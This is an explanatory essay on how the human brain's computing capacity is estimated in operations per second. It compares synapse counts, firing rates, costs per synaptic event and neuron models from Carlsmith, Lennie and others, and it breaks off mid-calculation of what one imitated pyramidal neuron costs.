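# How much the human brain computes, and whether human intelligence needed that much hardware

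## The question and the terms it uses

Estimates of the human brain's computing capacity express what the brain does in arithmetic operations per second, the unit engineers use for supercomputers. Published figures run from about 1e12 to above 1e21. (XeY means X times ten to the power Y, so 1e12 is a trillion.) Some people want such a number to guess when machines might do human mental work. Others want to know how much hardware human intelligence required.

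The brain's computing speed is often given as 1e18 operations per second, or one exaflop. Engineers call computers of that speed exascale, and people often say that these machines have caught up with the brain. *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*, a blog post by Advait Madhavan, a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), opens with a version of this claim. Madhavan writes that the brain performs the equivalent of an exaflop on 20 watts, whereas Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, needs 20 megawatts. When a reader asked in the comments what "equivalent" meant and how anyone had measured it, Madhavan pointed to a list of researchers' estimates between 1e15 and 1e18 and called the calculations back-of-the-envelope. Madhavan added that people do not know whether to count a spike, the electrical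 pulse of a nerve cell, as one bit of information, or less, or more.

The exaflop figure was the top of a range whose highest value was a thousand times its lowest, and it was calculated by multiplication, not measured. Whether an exascale machine "matches" the brain depends on what counts as an operation, how precise the operation is, and what the speaker means by "matches".

### Operations, rates and totals

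A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation, with significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. Engineers rate computers in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A petaflop is 1e15 FLOP/s, an exaflop is 1e18 and a zettaflop is 1e21. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so each of these units is three orders of magnitude larger than the one before it.

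FLOP/s measures how fast a system computes, and FLOP measures how much it computes in total, like a car's speed and the distance it has covered. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), the most thorough study of the subject, gives the example of ResNet-152, a neural network that labels pictures. The network uses about 1e10 FLOP on each picture, but training it took about 1e19 FLOP, a billion times as much. A brain that ran at 1e15 FLOP/s for thirty years, or about 1e9 seconds, would perform about 1e24 FLOP. The brain's capacity is a rate and the work evolution did to produce the brain is a total, so comparing them requires first specifying how long the brain runs.

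FLOP/s also does not measure a computer's memory, or whether it can move data to its processors fast enough to keep them busy. Joseph Carlsmith, who did the study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, assumes that both are adequate. He also assumes that someone has the right software, which may be very hard to create. Without these, a machine with enough FLOP/s might still fail to do what a brain does.

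### Precision

Computers store each number in a fixed count of bits. According to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, numbers with fewer bits take fewer transistors to process, so a chip can do more operations within the same limits of heat, energy and space, but each operation is less useful to the program. Nvidia's B200, a chip for AI data centres, reaches 1.8e16 FLOP/s on 4-bit numbers and only 4e13 on 64-bit numbers. At those peak rates, reaching an exaflop takes 56 chips with 4-bit numbers and 25,000 with 64-bit numbers.

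Supercomputer rankings use 64-bit operations. TOP500 (2026), which publishes the best-known ranking, puts the Chinese machine LineShine first at 2.198 exaflops on High Performance Linpack, a benchmark that involves solving large systems of linear equations. The same machine reaches 7.92 exaflops on a second benchmark that allows lower precision, according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world's most powerful supercomputer* (2026). On a third, whose patterns of calculation are closer to those of real scientific programs, it reaches 22 petaflops, one per cent of its Linpack speed.

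National totals mix units even more freely. *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (Global Times, 2026) reports that a Chinese official put the country's "intelligent computing capacity" at 2,592 exaflops in September 2026. The 500 machines on the TOP500 list total 19.57 exaflops, according to *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The totals differ partly because the list leaves out some hardware, but also because the list counts 64-bit operations and the official was using a different measure.

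It is not obvious which numerical precision to use when comparing the brain with an exaflop computer. Madhavan uses Frontier's 64-bit exaflop, although the same post describes neurons as low-precision elements. Brains do no floating-point arithmetic, as Shiller points out, so any figure for the brain in FLOP/s depends on assumptions about how to convert, including the precision.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

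Neurons are the cells that do most of the brain's fast signalling. A typical neuron receives signals on branching extensions called dendrites and sends them along a single long fibre, the axon. The neuron keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open and the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down the axon to its many endings. Each ending meets another cell at a synapse, usually across a very narrow gap. There the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that cross the gap and slightly raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. Modellers summarise the expected size of this effect in one number, the synaptic weight, which changes with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse. On the standard view, much of learning consists of changes in synaptic weights.

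A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse, and most estimates of the brain's computing capacity begin by counting these events. Counting them requires knowing the number of synapses, which researchers know much less well than the number of neurons. Carlsmith cites a physical count by Azevedo and colleagues, who found 86.1 ± 8.1 billion neurons in the average adult male brain. The usual figures for synapses lie between 1e14 and 1e15.

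*Scale of the Human Brain*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, shows why the brain's synapse count is uncertain. Researchers have sampled the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and estimate that it has about 1.4e14 synapses. AI Impacts found no convincing synapse densities for the rest of the brain, so it scaled up the neocortex figure. The neocortex takes up about 80 per cent of the brain's volume but uses only about 44 per cent of its energy, so the estimate for the whole brain is 1.3 times the neocortex figure if scaled by volume and 2.3 times if scaled by energy. That gives a range of 1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses. The number per neuron also varies widely around the average of a few thousand. The small granule cells of the cerebellum, which make up most of the brain's neurons, have only a handful each, while a Purkinje cell can have 200,000.

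How much information a synapse stores also affects the choice of precision. Bartol and colleagues, whom Carlsmith cites, estimated that one synapse stores at least 4.7 bits. If a synaptic weight doesn't hold much more than that, the 4-bit or 8-bit arithmetic of an AI chip is a closer comparison than the 64-bit arithmetic of the TOP500 list.

### What "equivalent to the brain" can mean

When Carlsmith began his study he expected to find an agreed meaning for phrases like "the FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain". He found several, and sorted them into four groups:

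1. The FLOP/s it takes to perform the tasks that the brain performs, by any method whatever.
2. The FLOP/s it takes to perform those tasks in a way that resembles the brain's own.
3. The FLOP/s it takes to run a system that can do the tasks and that some particular process could find, such as human engineering or a search like evolution.
4. Other analogies with computers, for instance the number of operations that the brain carries out each second.

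If any method counts, the answer depends on how efficient the best possible method is, which nobody knows. The number of spikes the brain uses for a task is a poor guide to this. For example, multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a great many spikes, but a computer does it in one FLOP.

Requiring a resemblance to the brain narrows the options but leaves open how close the resemblance must be. The neuroscientist Henry Markram, one source of the exaflop figure, was referring to the computer needed for a very detailed simulation of the brain. In 2018 he estimated that simulating the brain's molecules would take about 4e29 FLOP/s, more than eleven orders of magnitude above the exaflop figure. Carlsmith shows that the same difficulty arises with the MOS 6502, an old microprocessor that engineers understand down to the last transistor and that can run the video game *Donkey Kong*.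 The FLOP/s needed to play the game the way the 6502 does depend on whether a simulation copies every transistor, only the logic gates that the transistors form, or only the chip's general layout. Carlsmith has yet to hear a criterion that picks out one of these levels as the right one.

Findability is closer to what forecasters care about, since they want to know what people will build. But it also raises further questions about which systems a given research programme, training method or evolutionary search could reach, and with what data.

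The brain has no standard operation to count. Its ion channels (the pores that let charged particles through the membrane) open and close far more often than spikes reach synapses, so the total depends on which event is counted. Carlsmith thinks another analogy with computers is more promising. He considers the fewest FLOP/s that would suffice for any useful task a programmer of unlimited skill could program the machine to do. For Nvidia's V100 chip, the answer should be 1e14 FLOP/s, the chip's actual speed. For a brain, one would first have to decide whether programming it means teaching the person or adjusting the cells directly.

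Carlsmith looks for a number of FLOP/s that would be big enough, rather than a single equivalent. He explains the difference with a bridge. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge over a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. If the only such bridge in existence contains 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 are enough, but you can't tell from one example how few would do. If the existing bridge is made of steel, the question of how many bricks are "equivalent" to it has no clear answer until you say what you want to know.

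The amount the brain computes could still be close to the minimum its tasks require if the brain wastes no computation. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are nearly as efficient as possible and use most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim, but he notes that if it is right, facts about the brain are more informative about the least hardware that would suffice.

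### Computronium

Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli of MIT proposed computronium in 1991 as a kind of programmable matter, a material that could run a computer model of almost any real object. Later writers used the word more strictly, to mean a given amount of matter arranged into the best possible computer. "Best possible" can mean the best that physics allows, with every atom in its ideal place, or the best that engineers could build with the materials they have now. People also use the word loosely for any hardware in the same class as the brain.

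The claim that human intelligence needed computronium depends on how strictly the term is used. In the strict sense, where physics sets the limit, the claim means that the brain computes nearly as well as matter can, and that much less computing power would not have been enough. In the loose sense, it means only that much less would not have been enough.

### The argument in four premises

The argument below combines two bodies of writing, one on estimates of the brain's hardware and one on how hard it was for evolution to produce intelligence. It does not come from any single author.

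1. The human brain runs at about an exaflop or more.
2. Glia, the cells of the nervous system that are not neurons, add to that figure, and so do the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord.
3. So human intelligence needed hardware at the level of computronium.
4. Producing that intelligence also needed a very large population, tested in the real world over a very long time.

Premises 1 and 2 concern the rate at which an existing system computes. Premise 3 concerns the least computation that would have sufficed. The word "so" therefore marks an inference from how much one system computes to how much any such system must compute. Premise 4 concerns the search that found the brain rather than the running of one, and the relevant quantity is the search's total computation, measured in FLOP.

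The sections on synaptic events and on single neurons test premise 1, and the section on glia and the outlying nerves tests premise 2. Two more sections check the resulting figure against independent evidence, the first using the brain's energy supply and wiring and the second using the tasks that machines already perform. For premise 3, the energy section covers how far the brain is from physical limits, and a separate section covers whether intelligence needed the capacity the brain has. Two sections cover premise 4. One adds up the computation that evolution did, and the other is about whether its population, time and testing were required.

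## Counting events at synapses

Most published estimates of the brain's computing rate come from one procedure. The estimator counts the synaptic events that happen each second, then decides how many FLOP each event is worth:

FLOP/s = synapses × average spikes per second × FLOP per synaptic event

The formula includes the firing rate because a synapse receives a spike each time the sending neuron fires. Carlsmith uses 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 spike per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per event. The table gives the product of his low values, the product of his high values and a middle case.

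| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1e14 | 3e14 | 1e15 |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Synaptic events per second | 1e13 | 1e14 | 1e15 |
| FLOP per event | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| FLOP/s | 1e13 | 1e15 | 1e17 |

The range covers four orders of magnitude and reaches a tenth of an exaflop at most. Two of those orders come from the number of operations assigned to each event, one from the synapse count, and one from the firing rate.

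### The number of synapses

AI Impacts' figure of 1.4e14 synapses for the neocortex is somewhat low. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) uses a density of 7e8 synapses per cubic millimetre, and its figures for the surface area and thickness of the human cortex give a volume of 475,000 cubic millimetres. Multiplying the two gives 3.3e14 synapses in the cortex.

Newer work gives similar densities. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (2024) uses 6.6e8 synapses per cubic millimetre. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* (2025) reports a direct count in the human entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. The researchers analysed 8,605 synapses in three dimensions, and their counts for the upper layers work out at about 5e8 per cubic millimetre. Their samples excluded cell bodies and blood vessels, so the density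 of the whole region must be somewhat lower. At 5e8 per cubic millimetre, the entire cortex would hold 2.4e14 synapses.

The method of counting can change these numbers by a factor of two or three. Many synapses sit on spines, small knobs on the dendrites, and some researchers count spines instead of synapses. *Spatially targeted inhibitory rhythms differentially affect neuronal integration* (2026) warns that such counts may be about three times too low, because observers miss the spines that point towards or away from the microscope. Other estimates multiply the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (2024) halves the product because every synapse joins two neurons. This is correct if the figure per neuron includes both the synapses a neuron receives and those it makes, but wrong if it includes only one kind.

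None of this takes the total outside Carlsmith's range. Even Lennie's high density gives less than 8e14 when scaled up to the whole brain by energy use, as AI Impacts did.

### How often neurons fire

Popular articles often say that neurons fire up to 200 times a second. Some neurons can do so briefly, but the formula needs an average over all neurons, including the quiet ones. The brain's energy supply keeps that average low, and Lennie calculated how low for the human cortex:

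1. Every spike uses energy, because cells must pump back the ions that crossed their membranes and recycle the chemicals they released. Lennie put the cost at 2.4e9 molecules of ATP, the fuel of the cell. About half of this goes on the spike's effects in the receiving neurons.
2. Measurements of glucose consumption imply that the cortex makes about 3.4e21 molecules of ATP per minute.
3. About half of that, 1.7e21, runs the pumps that keep sodium and potassium in balance.
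4. Neurons and glia use 1.3e21 just to hold their resting voltages, whether or not anything fires.
5. The remaining 3.9e20 per minute is available for spikes. Divided among 1.9e10 cortical neurons, at 2.2e9 molecules for the pumping that each spike requires, it pays for 0.16 spikes per second, or one spike every six seconds.

The result depends on a small difference between two large numbers. If the pumps took 60 per cent of the energy instead of half, the amount left for spikes would nearly double. Lennie therefore repeated the calculation with several inputs changed together, all so that spikes used less energy or more energy was available. The rate rose to 0.94 spikes per second. With the original inputs, at an average of 1.8 spikes per second the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

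Neurons outside the neocortex may fire more often than those in it. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* assumes that energy use is proportional to volume times firing rate. The neocortex has 80 per cent of the brain's volume, uses 44 per cent of its energy and fires at an estimated 0.16 spikes per second, so the average for the whole brain would be 0.8 × 0.16 / 0.44, or 0.29 spikes per second. AI Impacts has little confidence in this calculation, and its best guess is 0.1 to 2. Carlsmith narrows the range to 0.1 to 1, mainly because Lennie's 0.94 was already a deliberate overestimate.

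Recordings from living brains usually show higher rates, partly because the recording methods favor active cells. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* (Levenstein and Okun, 2022) describes the older method, in which an experimenter pushed a metal electrode slowly through the cortex until it met a cell that was firing vigorously. Hundreds of neurons lie within range of an electrode's tip, so such cells can't be common if the experimenter had to search for one. Researchers insert newer probes without searching for active cells, which gives a fairer sample, but the probes still miss silent cells, and cells that fire only a few times are hard to tell apart.

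Researchers disagree about how much to correct for this. AI Impacts divides recorded rates by about ten, citing an estimate that 90 per cent of neurons are too quiet for electrodes to detect. Levenstein and Okun think most of these neurons fire slowly rather than not at all. They cite a study in which researchers placed fine glass pipettes against single cells in the mouse cortex, whether or not the cells were active. Only 14 of 106 cells fired less than once in 100 seconds. Levenstein and Okun estimate from the same data that about a quarter of cells fire more than 10 times a second. Their fitted curve has a mean of about 8 spikes per second, or 7 with the silent cells included, which is several times the top of Carlsmith's range.

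Mice are an imperfect guide to human firing rates. Lennie calculated that a spike in human cortex uses 3.3 times as much energy as one in a rat's, while a gram of human cortex burns glucose at a third of the rat's rate. Both differences suggest that human neurons fire less often than rodent ones, though they don't show how much less.

*MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta* (2024) reports on 1,854 units recorded from patients with electrodes in their brains as they navigated a virtual environment. The median rate was 2.0 spikes per second, and the mean must be higher because a few very active cells pull it up. But some of these units were several neurons that the researchers could not separate. *Efficient and reliable spike sorting from neural recordings* (2025) explains that a merged unit has the summed rate of all its members, and that slow neurons tend to disappear into merged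 groups. Both effects make the average neuron seem to fire more often than it does.

*Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (2026) cites a review of such biases, which found that most evidence points to a long-tailed distribution of firing rates that peaks just below 1 per second. The paper's simulated neurons averaged about 1 per second.

The energy budget is the better guide to the average because it covers every neuron, including those that electrodes miss. But the recordings make it hard to rule out a human average of 2 or 3 spikes per second, and Carlsmith's upper value of 1 may be a little low. An average of 10 would mean that Lennie's estimate was off by one or two orders of magnitude. It would also raise the top of the range to 1e18 FLOP/s, an exaflop, but only if the synapse count and the operations per event were also at their highest estimates.

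Those high values are unlikely to occur together. A neuron with more synapses uses more energy per spike, so on a fixed energy supply it must fire less often. Lennie's inputs, 3.3e14 synapses at 0.16 spikes per second, give 5e13 synaptic events per second in the cortex, and the lenient version gives 3e14.

### The price of one event

Carlsmith's lower estimate is one FLOP for each spike that arrives at a synapse, because a program can represent the arrival by adding the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Artificial neural networks also multiply each weight by the strength of the incoming signal. A program that simulates individual spikes can skip this multiplication because a spike either arrives or doesn't, so the program adds the full weight or nothing.

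Many spikes that arrive at a synapse release no transmitter, and Lennie assumed that this happens half the time. A program can imitate these failures by drawing a random number at each event, which Paul Christiano thought would take little compute. Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, considered it an open question whether the brain controls this randomness in some more complicated way.

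A spike's effect also unfolds over time. Channels in the receiving membrane open and then close over some milliseconds, so the voltage rises and fades in a pulse. The timing can matter because two overlapping pulses may make a neuron fire when two separate ones would not. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who compares biological and electronic circuits, estimated that calculating a 20-millisecond pulse takes 40 FLOP per event. Carlsmith was not sure exactly what Sarpeshkar had in mind, but set his upper estimate at 100 FLOP to cover this calculation and leave some room for other complications.

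There is good reason to think that 40 FLOP per event is too much. If the synapses on a neuron all produce pulses of the same shape, and the pulses add up, a program can sum the incoming weights first and apply the shape once to the total, with the same result as calculating each pulse separately. The computation per event then falls back to about one addition, plus a calculation for each neuron. The shortcut fails where pulses differ in shape between synapses or where one pulse changes the effect of another, as happens with some receptors. Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought models could summarise the pulses easily or leave them out.

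These FLOP do not need to be very precise. Bartol and colleagues estimated at least 4.7 bits per synapse, which corresponds to about 26 distinguishable strengths. Other estimates are lower, and one paper that Carlsmith cites suggests that some synapses may have only two strengths. For the neuron's voltage, he cites 6 to 7 bits. He guesses that 8-bit numbers would be adequate, so the range of 1e13 to 1e17 is in 8-bit operations, not the 64-bit operations used in supercomputer rankings.

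### Why older estimates were higher

Earlier authors used the same formula with other inputs, and Carlsmith's review gives enough detail to redo their calculations. In 1999, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil assumed that the brain has 1e14 connections, each performing 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2e16 calculations per second. The rate of 200 is closer to a maximum than to an average. In a later book, he derived a similar total from a reset time of five milliseconds, which would limit each connection to 200 calculations per second.

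The philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed in 1998 that the brain has 1e11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, and that each synapse carries 100 signals a second of 5 bits each. The product is 2.5e17, which Bostrom gave as 1e17 operations per second. By Lennie's figures, neurons firing 100 times a second would raise the energy use of the cortex to about 79 times its normal level. Since the cortex normally uses 44 per cent of the brain's energy and the brain uses a fifth of the body's, the cortex would then need about seven times as much energy as the whole body normally uses.

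The table repeats these two calculations with Carlsmith's firing rates. It also includes four estimates that Carlsmith reviews, by Ralph Merkle (1989), Robert Freitas (1996), Sarpeshkar (2010) and Max Tegmark (2017).

| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second | Operations per event | Operations per second | At 0.1 to 1 spike per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 1e15 | 10 | 1 | 1e16 | 1e14 to 1e15 |
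| Freitas | 1e13 | 10 | 1/64 | 1.6e12 | 1.6e10 to 1.6e11 |
| Bostrom | 5e14 | 100 | 5 | 2.5e17 | 2.5e14 to 2.5e15 |
| Kurzweil | 1e14 | 200 | 1 | 2e16 | 1e13 to 1e14 |
| Sarpeshkar | 2.4e14 | 5 | 50 | 6e16 | 1.2e15 to 1.2e16 |
| Tegmark | 1e15 | 1 | 1 | 1e15 | 1e14 to 1e15 |

With the lower rates, Kurzweil's figure drops by a factor of 200 to 2,000 and Bostrom's by 100 to 1,000. Freitas, the exception in the table, took each spike to carry one bit and counted 64 bits as one operation, because the largest supercomputers used 64-bit numbers, whereas Bostrom counted every bit as an operation. These assumptions alone make Bostrom's result 320 times the size of Freitas's. Their different synapse counts and firing rates account for another factor of 500.

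The agreement among the other estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because they all count spikes at synapses. Carlsmith points out that if this approach is wrong, none of them is a good guide.

### How the same synapses give an exaflop

Brain simulations usually advance in small steps of simulated time, often one millisecond. Some modellers count a calculation at every synapse in every step, whether or not a spike has arrived. At one FLOP per calculation, 1e15 synapses and 1,000 steps per second give 1e18 FLOP/s. Counting only the spikes that arrive, at one per synapse per second and one FLOP each, gives 1e15 FLOP/s. The first estimate is 1,000 times higher because it includes the 999 steps out of every 1,000 in which no spike arrives.

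In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom also estimated that simulating the brain as a network of spiking neurons would take an exaflop. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, this was the lowest of their estimates for the three levels of detail that participants in a brain emulation workshop found most plausible. The other two were 1e22 and 1e25. Carlsmith says that the method Sandberg and Bostrom used elsewhere, with 10 FLOP per synapse per step, would have given 1e19 for the spiking network.

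Whether to count idle synapses depends on what the estimate is for. Someone buying a computer may need to count them, because ordinary chips do as much work to multiply by zero as by any other number, and a program that skips the zeros can lose time finding them. This is a limitation of the chips, and some manufacturers already design hardware that avoids it.

The case against counting idle synapses is stronger when the question is how much computation would be enough. In the simple model, an idle synapse changes nothing, so there is nothing to calculate. Counting idle synapses also makes the total depend on the time step the modeller chooses. With steps of a tenth of a millisecond, the same brain would need 1e19 FLOP/s.

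A program often doesn't need to update a synapse between spikes, even though the last pulse and the chemical traces that affect learning are still fading. If a quantity x decays exponentially with time constant τ, its value after a gap of length Δt is x·e^(−Δt/τ). The program can apply this formula when the next spike arrives, which takes perhaps ten FLOP per event and none in between. It needs small time steps only where the quantity depends on something else that keeps changing, such as the voltage of the surrounding membrane.

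Working simulations have used this approach. In 2009, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues simulated a cortex on an IBM supercomputer, updating neurons at every step but synapses only when a spike arrived. They still estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would need more than 1e18 FLOP/s, so the method does not guarantee a low total. Carlsmith counts no computation for idle synapses, but acknowledges that if this is wrong, his estimate could rise by a few orders of magnitude. Neurons, however, may need computation at every step to determine whether they fire.

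### The cost of learning

The count so far treats synaptic weights as fixed. Since people can learn new tasks, a machine that matched the brain would have to change its weights. Nobody knows how the brain does this, and Carlsmith counts learning among the largest uncertainties in the method.

Some synaptic changes are too rare to matter to the compute estimate. In adult mice, 3 to 5 per cent of dendritic spines appear or vanish over two weeks. If 1e15 human synapses turned over at that rate, there would be about 3e7 changes per second, compared with 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events per second. Even if each change took a million FLOP, all of them together would take less than 1e14 FLOP per second.

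Changes in the strength of existing synapses are more frequent, and their cost depends on the rule that governs them:

- **Hebbian rules**, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the neurons on either side of it. In a simple version the program multiplies the two activities together, multiplies the result by a learning rate and perhaps a reward signal, and adds it to the weight. Carlsmith puts this at 3 to 5 FLOP per update.
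- **Gradient methods** train most AI systems. They work out how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, and adjust the weights to reduce it. The calculation runs backwards through the network and costs about as much as running it forwards, so a network that learns needs roughly twice the computation of a static one. Three of Carlsmith's experts favoured estimates in this range, though researchers disagree about whether neurons could use such a method.
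- **Multi-variable synapses** store several interacting quantities that change at different speeds, so that new memories do not quickly overwrite old ones. Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a model of this kind in 2016. Carlsmith's very uncertain estimate is 2 to 30 times the cost of a model with one number per synapse. In one test, adding 30 variables to each synapse only made the program take 1.5 to 2 times as long.

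Some learning rules need much more computation. Second-order gradient methods also calculate how the slope of the error changes, and the computation per step grows far faster than the size of the network. Christiano thought it very implausible that the brain uses such a method, and Carlsmith found nobody who had proposed a biological mechanism for one.

Carlsmith also uses energy as a rough check. He reads Lennie's energy budget as assigning more than half of the cortex's energy to ordinary signalling, leaving less than half for learning and everything else. That reading appears to count the 13 per cent used for spikes twice. Lennie assigns 28 per cent to maintaining neurons' resting voltages and 13 per cent to spikes, a total of 41 per cent. If computation were proportional to energy, and all the remaining energy went on learning, the brain's total computation would be about 2.4 times that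 of signalling alone. That factor is still small compared with the hundredfold range in FLOP per event, and energy is only a loose guide to FLOP.

Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event for learning, the same as for transmission. Adding the two at most doubles the total, which makes little difference to a range of four orders of magnitude. His budget would be too small if learning required a calculation at every synapse in every millisecond, or if, as the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him, the brain learned mainly by adjusting its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses.

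### Carlsmith's conclusion and its later use

After comparing this method with three others, Carlsmith concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is required at under 10 per cent. These are the personal judgements of someone trained in philosophy. He consulted more than 30 experts, but warns that the way he found them may have favoured people inclined to low estimates.

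Carlsmith also thinks the arguments for going below 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s are stronger than those for going above it. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020), a shorter account of the work, gives some reasons. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's activity, so a model might not need to include every one. Evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch and was limited to slow, unreliable parts. Applying the same kind of counting to the components of an engineered computer might also overestimate its FLOP/s. But he adds that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computation is enough than to show that it is necessary, which may bias the comparison.

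Recent work still uses numbers of this size. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) calculates how much machine computation a civilisation's energy supply could support, and converts the result into human brains by counting each brain as 1e16 FLOP/s. The paper gives a range of 1e15 to 1e17 and says that counting only the spikes that cross synapses gives the low end. Even the low end is a high estimate, since 1e15 events per second requires the highest synapse count and the highest firing rate in Carlsmith's range. Sharma uses 1e16 FLOP/s as a rough yardstick and does not claim that it would be enough to reproduce a mind.

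A count of synaptic events therefore gives little support to the premise that the brain runs at an exaflop or more. At 1e13 to 1e15 events per second, an exaflop would require 1,000 to 100,000 FLOP per event, far more than simple models of a synapse need. If the brain does compute that much, most of the computation probably happens inside neurons after the signals arrive.

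## How much a single neuron computes

After signals arrive at its synapses, a neuron either fires or stays silent. Programs that simulate this behavior range from a single comparison to thousands of differential equations. The choice of program changes the estimate of how much the whole brain computes by eleven orders of magnitude.

The brain has at least a thousand synapses for every neuron. But most neuron models require a calculation at every time step, often a thousand times a second, while synaptic events are counted only when a spike reaches a synapse. The more frequent calculations make up for the smaller number of cells.

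### Five neuron models and their costs

Carlsmith worked out what five neuron models would cost if a computer ran each of them for 1e11 neurons.

| Model | FLOP | Per | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit | 1 | 10 ms | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich model | 13 | 1 ms | 1e15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1e17 |
| Beniaguev network | 1e7 | 1 ms | 1e21 |
| Detailed compartmental model | perhaps 1e10 | 1 ms | perhaps 1e24 |

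The threshold unit, which AI networks use, outputs the sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Eugene Izhikevich's model has two equations and reproduces many firing patterns of real neurons, such as a burst of spikes that gradually slows down. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, from the 1950s, describes how ion channels open and close as the voltage changes, but gives the whole cell a single voltage. A compartmental model divides the cell into many pieces, each with its own voltage and channels.

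For every model, the total is the FLOP per step times the steps per second times 1e11 neurons. The Izhikevich model takes 13 FLOP per step and 1,000 steps per second, for a total of 1.3e15 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model takes 120 FLOP per step and 10,000 steps per second, for a total of 1.2e17 FLOP/s. The second total is about 90 times larger because the model's more complicated equations take about nine times as many FLOP per step, and its shorter steps mean ten times as many per second.

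The highest figure is the least certain. Carlsmith got it by multiplying the amount of computation in the Beniaguev network by about a thousand, because an early version of that study reported that the network ran about 2,000 times faster than the compartmental model it approximated.

The lower figures also depend on how often the program has to run the model. Rahul Sarpeshkar counted 1,200 FLOP for each spike, enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model for one millisecond, and nothing between spikes. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, the brain needs between 1.2e13 and 1.2e14 FLOP/s, at least a thousand times less than the figure in the table. Paul Christiano similarly suggested that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over many steps and then calculate all its spikes for that period at once. But some simulated networks synchronise correctly only with steps of 0.001 milliseconds.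 With steps that short, even a neuron model that took 5 FLOP per step would need 5e17 FLOP/s for the brain.

Comparisons with real neurons have not settled which model is good enough. In one review that Carlsmith cites, simple models predicted 60 to 82 per cent of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. But the experimenters injected current directly into the cell body, so these tests bypassed anything the dendrites might compute.

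### A network that imitates one neuron

Dendrites process signals as well as carrying them to the cell body. Many excitatory synapses have NMDA receptors, channels that pass much more current when the membrane around them is already excited. The effect of a spike at such a synapse therefore depends on what neighbouring synapses have just received. If enough of them are active together, they can set off a local electrical pulse, called an NMDA spike, which may or may not make the whole cell fire.

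*Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, Beniaguev's 2023 doctoral thesis, describes an attempt to measure how complicated this makes a neuron. Beniaguev did the work with Idan Segev and Michael London at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and they first published it in 2021. They sent random spikes to the synapses of a detailed compartmental model of a large pyramidal cell from the rat's cortex, for more than 200 hours of simulated time. Then they trained artificial neural networks to predict, from the incoming spikes alone, the cell's voltage and whether it would fire in each millisecond.

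The researchers first tried the method on a much simpler neuron model, which adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A network with one hidden unit could imitate it. The pyramidal cell was much harder to imitate. Fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the layer before it, failed in every arrangement they tried. The first network to succeed was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same filters at each moment in time. It had seven layers with 128 channels each and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input.

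This network reached an AUC of 0.9911. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The network also explained 94.6 per cent of the variance in the cell's voltage.

The researchers then removed the NMDA currents from the simulated cell and adjusted the input so that the cell fired as often as before. A network with a single hidden layer of 128 units, using only 43 milliseconds of input, reached an AUC of 0.9913. To check that the result did not depend on the two network designs they had chosen, they trained 137 networks of different sizes and set an AUC of 0.9910 as the threshold for a good imitation. With NMDA currents, only networks of five to eight layers passed. The depth needed depends on the threshold, but Beniaguev reports that the difference between the two cells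 remained at other thresholds.

The experiment is good evidence that NMDA receptors make the simulated cell harder to predict, but weaker evidence about living neurons, because the networks imitated a model that received random inputs.

### From one cell to two zettaflops

Carlsmith calculated the network's running cost, and the study's lead author told him that the result looked about right:

1. The first layer applies 128 filters to 1,278 synaptic inputs over 35 time steps. That takes 1,278 × 35 × 128, or 5.7 million, multiplications, each followed by an addition.
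2. The other six layers take 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or 3.4 million.
3. The total is roughly 10 million per simulated millisecond, or 1e10 per second. Each multiplication with its addition counts as two FLOP, so one cell costs 2e10 FLOP/s.
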